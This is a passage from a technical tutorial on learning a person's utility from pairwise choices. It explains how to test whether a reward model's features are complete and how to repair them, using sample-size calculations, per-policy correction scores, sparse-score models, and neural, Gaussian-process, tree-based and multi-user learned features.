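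Comparing two models on the same held-out answers is more informative than a single accuracy figure, because the same noise affects both. If a richer model clearly predicts better, as it did for most of the drivers, the simpler one leaves something out. If it doesn't, as with the language models, the simpler model may be adequate, or the richer one may have had too little data.

In their final question, Johnston and colleagues ask the person to choose between two policies that the learner would recommend. This tests the recommendation without depending on the estimated utility being right. Participants in the heart study could similarly have been asked to choose between the current policy and the optimised one.

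## Testing the feature set and repairing it

More answers of the same kind make the weights more precise whether or not the model is right, so a designer has to look for the model's failures deliberately. It makes sense to check first for missing measurements, then for poor predictions, and finally to ask the person about the result.

### Pairs with equal features

The learner finds two policies that behave differently but have nearly equal feature vectors, and shows the person runs of both. It shows runs because a feature table would only contain two nearly identical columns. If the features are complete, the person should pick each policy about half the time. A consistent preference means the person cares about something the features don't measure.

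Suppose the designer of the delivery robots suspects that loudness matters. The learner collects pairs that match on speed and smoothness, and counts how often the person picks the quieter robot. A 70 percent preference corresponds to a utility difference of 0.85 at β = 1, which is large enough to be worth finding. To tell 70 percent from 50 percent, the learner needs about

m = [(z₁ × 0.5 + z₂ × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / 0.2]²

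answers. The 0.2 is the gap between the two percentages, and 0.5 and √(0.7 × 0.3) are the standard deviations of a single answer in the two cases. Accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm sets z₁ to 1.64, and accepting a 20 percent risk of missing a real preference sets z₂ to 0.84, which gives 37 answers. The designer would then conclude that loudness matters if the person picks the quieter robot at least 24 times. An indifferent person does this 4.9 percent of the time, and a person with a 70 percent preference does it 81 percent of the time.

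| Risk of a false alarm | Risk of missing a 70% preference | Answers, if the designer predicts the direction | Answers, if the preference could go either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 37 | 47 |
| 5% | 10% | 50 | 62 |
| 1% | 10% | 77 | 88 |

The test needs many more answers when no particular missing feature is suspected. If the pairs differ in all sorts of ways, the learner can't count how many answers favor the same direction, but it can still ask about each pair twice, well apart, and check how often the two answers agree. An indifferent person's answers agree 50 percent of the time, and those of a person who prefers one option in each pair and picks it 70 percent of the time agree only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of the time. Telling these apart takes about 240 pairs, or 480 answers, so it is worth watching some runs and guessing what might matter before asking anyone.

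A nonlinear utility can't cause a failure in this test, because any function of the features gives equal utilities to policies with equal features. For the same reason, adding squares and products of the existing features can't fix a failure. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because it covers only properties that differed within the pairs. If all the robots have the same motor, for example, the feature set may pass even though it omits motor noise and the person hates that noise.

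### The ceiling on accuracy

Because people change their answers, the designer needs to know how accurate any model could be. Suppose the learner repeats 50 questions and gets the same answer to 41 of them. The earlier formula for repeated answers then puts the ceiling on accuracy at about 90 percent. With only 50 repeats, the 95 percent interval for that ceiling runs from about 81 to 95 percent. A held-out accuracy of 65 percent would clearly be a bad result, but 80 percent might be as good as any model could do.

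The formula overstates the ceiling when some questions are harder than others. If a person always gives the same answer to half of the questions and guesses on the rest, 75 percent of repeated answers agree. The formula then gives a ceiling of 85 percent, but no model could predict more than 75 percent of the answers.

Low accuracy can also mean the learner has too few answers. The designer can check by fitting the weights to half the answers and then to all of them. If held-out accuracy rises from 68 to 74 percent, more answers will probably help. If it stays at 70 percent when the ceiling is 90, the problem must be either the features or the linear formula.

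### Holding out whole policies

The learner will later score policies that nobody has compared, so the designer should test it on policies left out of fitting. Setting aside random answers is not enough, because most of the policies in them will also appear in the answers used for fitting. With 20 policies and an answer for each of the 190 pairs, setting aside five policies leaves 105 pairs for fitting. Of the other 85 pairs, 75 compare a policy used in fitting with one set aside, and 10 compare two that were set aside.

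Much lower accuracy on the pairs with new policies suggests a problem with the feature set. A common cause is an omitted property that correlates with a measured one among the policies used for fitting, as safety did with speed. Having too many features has the same effect. When only 15 policies remain for fitting, 14 independent features would generalise no better than a table with a separate utility for each policy.

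Random policies may still make the test too easy if a search will later produce unusual ones. The designer can instead set aside all the deepest trees, or the last generation of the search, for testing. Similarly, Katz and colleagues used 75 test questions that showed new drives, each optimised for a randomly drawn weight vector, instead of reusing those the drivers had seen during learning.

### Adding squares and products

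To check the linear formula, the designer adds squares and products of the features, fits both models to the same answers and compares their predictions on held-out ones. Only the answers on which the predictions differ matter. Suppose they differ on 40 of 200 held-out answers, and the richer model predicts 27 of these correctly. That raises accuracy by 7 percentage points, and if the models were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 percent of the time. The designer should then look for the terms responsible and work out what they represent, such as a threshold at which parcels break.

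Utility may still be nonlinear even if a richer model predicts no better. In Liu and colleagues' horse-racing experiment, the model with every feature and interaction correctly predicted the first two horses in order in only 2 of 229 test races, compared with 13 for the model whose features were selected by a lasso. If they had tried only the full list, they might have concluded that features were useless. The extra terms therefore need a penalty, and testing a few well-chosen ones is better than testing them all.

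### Showing the person the result

Finally, the designer can show the person the estimated trade-offs and the chosen policy. Raw weights mean little to most people, but they can say whether they would accept one more jolt for 10 more metres. The two answers are most useful in combination:

| | Accepts the policy | Rejects the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the trade-offs | No problem found | A feature is probably missing, or utility is not linear |
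| Rejects the trade-offs | The weights may be wrong without affecting this choice | The weights are probably wrong |

People may agree with a recommendation just because it looks authoritative. It is safer to show them the chosen policy next to a strong alternative without saying which one the program recommends. Asking about trade-offs also has limits. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* that people often can't fully explain why they prefer one behaviour to another. If a person's stated trade-offs contradict their choices, the designer shouldn't automatically trust the stated trade-offs.

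With several users, the designer can also compare the policies computed for each of them. Katz and colleagues computed the best drive for each of their 15 drivers and found that the four hand-written features gave nearly identical drives for everyone except one person, who had picked many drives that went backwards. If people who answer differently all get the same policy, the features may be too crude to express how they differ.

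### Asking for reasons

When people consistently prefer one of two policies with equal features, the most direct way to repair the feature set is to ask them why. If several say that one robot is noisy, the designer can measure loudness and add it to φ. This keeps the utility readable and adds only one weight, but someone has to compute the new feature for every policy.

Reasons can also help estimate the weights of features already on the list. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) collect two kinds of answers besides the overall choices. First, the person says which option is better on each feature, and the learner fits these answers together with the overall choices. Second, the person describes which features mattered. For each feature they don't mention, the learner swaps the two options' values and assumes the choice would stay the same.

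Suppose a person prefers robot C, with speed 0.3 and smoothness 0.9, to robot A, with speed 0.9 and smoothness 0.1, and mentions only smoothness. The learner adds an artificial pair with the speeds swapped, in which (0.9, 0.9) beats (0.3, 0.1). Starting from zero weights, the real answer contributes 0.5 × (−0.6, 0.8) to the update and the artificial one contributes 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8). The sum is (0, 0.8), so the learner no longer infers that the person dislikes speed. With five unmentioned features, one answer produces 31 artificial pairs.

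People may leave out features they care about. The person with true weights of 2 and 4 may mention only smoothness because it decided this choice, and the swap would then push the learned weight on speed towards zero. Peng and colleagues reduce this risk by swapping only values from the pair itself, which assumes only that the unmentioned feature was irrelevant to this choice, not that it is irrelevant in general. The artificial pairs contain no independent evidence, so a learner that counts them as real answers will be overconfident.

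In experiments on choosing mushrooms and booking flights, Peng and colleagues found that combining questions about single features with overall choices needed fewer comparisons than overall choices alone. A study with people found no significant increase in effort. They also describe a case where the method can't work. A person may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounce, colour or size, so no question about single features would explain the choice.

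*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) lets people tick reasons for their choices, such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". A neural network trained on 350 annotated comparisons learns to predict both the choice and the reasons. A simulated off-road vehicle reached its goal in 77.5 percent of runs when it used the learned reward in addition to its task reward, and in 67.5 percent with the task reward alone. This comparison shows the benefit of human feedback as a whole but can't isolate the contribution of the reasons. A fixed list of reasons can't reveal a property the designer never thought of, so it should include an open "something else" field.

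### A separate score on top of the features

If nobody can name or measure what is missing, the learner can give each policy its own correction:

u(πᵢ) = θ·fᵢ + aᵢ.

The score aᵢ is the part of policy i's utility that the features don't explain. The learner estimates θ and all the scores together by maximising

ℓ(θ, a) − (λ/2)(θ₁² + … + θ_d²) − (λ_a/2)(a₁² + … + a_N²).

The second penalty shrinks the scores towards zero, so a policy only gets a large correction if enough answers support it. Suppose the features predict that robot D is exactly as good as a rival, but the person picks D in only 30 percent of their comparisons because it is loud. With λ_a = 1, and everything else held fixed:

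| Comparisons of D | Score a_D | Predicted chance of picking D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | −0.58 | 36% |
| 100 | −0.81 | 31% |
| Unlimited | −0.85 | 30% |

A new policy starts with a score of zero, so the learner judges it by its features alone. As the learner gets more answers about familiar policies, it can correct the fixed error that a missing feature causes. The learner can choose λ_a using held-out answers.

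The drawback is that the scores provide no explanation and don't transfer to new robots. If a program generates another loud robot, its score starts at zero, and a search can't target quiet robots because no feature measures loudness.

### When scores and weights are confused

The robots' separate scores need a penalty or some other restriction, because otherwise they can account for the effects of the features. For robots A to D, weights of 2 and 4 with no separate scores give the same utilities as weights of zero with each robot's score set to its utility. Both versions predict every answer about these four robots equally well, but their predictions for a new robot differ because the second version ignores its features.

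Liu and colleagues list three ways earlier work resolves this: informative priors, orthogonality constraints and sparse scores. The ridge penalty on the scores is an informative prior. An orthogonality constraint requires the scores to be uncorrelated with every feature, so the model attributes to the features everything they can explain. This suits the covariate-assisted ranking estimation (CARE) model in *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates* (2022), in which an item's score is what its features can't explain. But the constraint doesn't recover the true weights when a feature is missing. For example, if faster robots leave less room around people, the weight on speed still includes part of the person's concern for safety.

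Fan, Hou and Yu (2024), in *Covariate Assisted Entity Ranking with Sparse Intrinsic Scores*, instead assume that at most k of the N policies have a nonzero score. The weights and scores are then identifiable, meaning that only one combination fits unlimited data, if

2k + d + 1 ≤ N.

Two explanations with k nonzero scores each can differ in the scores of at most 2k policies, so the remaining N − 2k policies must determine the d weights and the arbitrary constant in utility. With 200 policies and four features, up to 97 policies could have their own scores. The features must also be non-degenerate, and this condition must rule out features that a few scores could reproduce. For example, if only one tree tests the applicant's age, no comparison can separate the weight on age from that tree's own score.

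A lasso penalty sets most of the scores to exactly zero, and a designer should inspect the policies with nonzero scores. This works well if a few robots have a squeaky wheel. It works badly for loudness, which varies across all the robots, because many small scores would violate the assumption that most scores are zero.

Fan and colleagues also turn the model into a formal test of whether the features explain everything. They estimate each policy's score, correct for the bias that the penalty causes, divide by the standard error and take the largest absolute value. The usual threshold of 1.96 would be far too low, because with 200 independent scores the largest absolute value exceeds about 3.7 in 5 percent of cases even if the features are complete. They find the right threshold by simulation, which allows for dependence between the scores. A value above it suggests that a feature is missing,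 and the policy with that value is a good place to start looking for it.

The 2026 theory by Liu and colleagues makes the opposite assumption. Every item has an unrestricted score, and only d₀ of the many candidate features matter. The features can also change from one comparison to the next, as the weight a horse carries does from race to race. Their model is identifiable exactly when two conditions hold:

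- The comparisons connect all the items.
- After removing everything that item scores could explain from the feature differences, any 2d₀ of the remaining feature columns are linearly independent.

A feature that never changes within a policy, such as the depth of a tree, fails the second condition because the separate scores can explain it completely. The theory therefore doesn't cover the usual policy features. It could cover features of the run on screen, such as its number of jolts, since these differ between runs of the same policy. *Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates* (2024) studies the same kind of model with fewer features and notes that the model reduces to CARE when the features don't change.

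Unrestricted scores also require many comparisons. Liu and colleagues' accuracy guarantee needs many more than N × d₀ times a factor that is larger when the items are poorly connected. For 200 policies and four relevant features, that means well over 800 comparisons. Fewer may be enough, but this requirement grows with N, and features were meant to remove that dependence. For one person and a growing set of policies, shrunken scores are the better choice.

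### Letting a neural network add a feature

If squares and products improve the predictions but no simple formula works, a neural network can learn another feature. In the driving study, the network's output lies between −1 and 1, a similar scale to the hand-written features. The network has about 600 parameters, and Katz and colleagues trained it on only 70 answers per driver. To limit overfitting, they repeated the training 40 times and kept the five networks that best predicted 30 further answers. Adding more than one learned feature was redundant.

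The new feature improved predictions for nearly every driver and produced more varied drives, but it came with no description of what it rewarded. Katz and colleagues had to work that out by plotting its value against heading, speed and position, and because it had four inputs, each plot showed only a slice of it. For the one driver whose predictions did not improve, the best drive under the new utility was also not reliably safe.

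A learned feature can't make up for a missing measurement. The network received the distance to the other car but not whether that car was ahead or behind, so it treated both cases the same. With that input added, the feature learned for one driver showed a preference for being in front. Before training a network, the designer should run the test with equal features and add any measurements it shows to be missing.

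### Gaussian processes and trees

A Gaussian process can replace the weighted sum with a flexible function of the same features. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a robot that plays mini-golf with eight targets of different value. Two features, the speed and angle of the shot, determine where the ball goes. A linear utility in the angle would always favour shooting as far as possible to one side, so it would need more features, such as the distance to each target. A Gaussian process can put a separate peak at every target using only the original two features.

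A Gaussian process utility with a distance-based kernel has no weights, so it has no constant rate of exchange between features. The designer can plot the whole function when there are two features, but not when there are six. The model also needs comparisons throughout the feature space, and Bıyık and colleagues assume a small number of features for computational reasons. As a compromise, the designer can add a linear kernel to the distance-based one, which gives a linear utility plus a smooth correction. The correction fades far from any comparison, but the linear part still makes a prediction there.

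Tree-based rewards are easier to read. The tree here describes what the person wants, in contrast to the decision trees that act as policies. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, build one in four stages:

1. Estimate a separate score for each run from the comparisons.
2. Give each leaf of the tree the average score per step of the runs that pass through it, weighted by how long they stay there.
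3. Add the split that removes the most wrong predictions, and repeat.
4. Remove splits that are not worth the added size.

For example, if a leaf contains 30 steps from a run that scores 0.8 per step and 10 steps from one that scores 0.2, its reward is (30 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2)/40 = 0.65. In simulated aircraft-handling tasks, trees with about 20 leaves were broadly competitive with neural networks.

A tree can express the rule that parcels break below a certain smoothness in a single split, while a linear utility would need a new feature. But everything within a leaf gets the same reward, so small improvements don't change the reward until they cross a threshold. The method also starts by scoring the runs, which requires enough comparisons to connect them. Bewley and colleagues compare each new run with several old ones, and they regrow the tree from scratch because continuing from the old tree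 kept poor early splits. For a person who has answered only 20 questions, a linear utility with one or two threshold features is a safer choice.

### Features learned from many users

The methods so far rely on one person for all the evidence needed to fit a richer model. Barreto and colleagues instead use many people's answers to train a language model that produces d features for any response, and they learn a separate weight vector for each user along with it. For a new user, they freeze the features and fit only the weights by ordinary logistic regression, as with hand-written features.

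A test of the method used about 61,000 training comparisons of chatbot responses from simulated users, who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. The model did not see these properties and had to learn its own features. With 32 learned features and ten answers from each new user, it correctly predicted about 70 percent of the answers of 500 users who had not contributed to the training. When the features came from a model trained without regard to which user gave which answer, fitting new weights to them was no better than using one utility for everyone. Learning useful shared features therefore seems to require knowing which answers came from the same user.

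Ten answers can't determine 32 weights, so the predictions must depend partly on how the fitting procedure selects among the weight vectors that fit those answers. Barreto and colleagues found that 30 answers worked well and that more answers improved accuracy only slightly.

Their theory also indicates how to collect the training data. With a fixed number of users, the error bound never reaches zero, however many answers each user gives. With a fixed total number of answers, the bound is lowest when each answer comes from a different user. In practice, some users have to answer more than one question so that the model can learn how one user's answers are related.

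The new user saves time, but someone first has to collect thousands of answers from other people. The learned features also have no names, so the weights may predict well without showing what the person values. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding hand-written features for agreed qualities such as safety, which would keep at least part of the utility readable.

It is also uncertain how well the method works for real individuals. In a second experiment, reward models trained on human preferences replaced users, and the method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. But each reward model represents the average of a group, and all of them scored texts. To apply the method to delivery robots, a company would need many customers to compare policies, and it should test the features on customers whose answers it had set aside.
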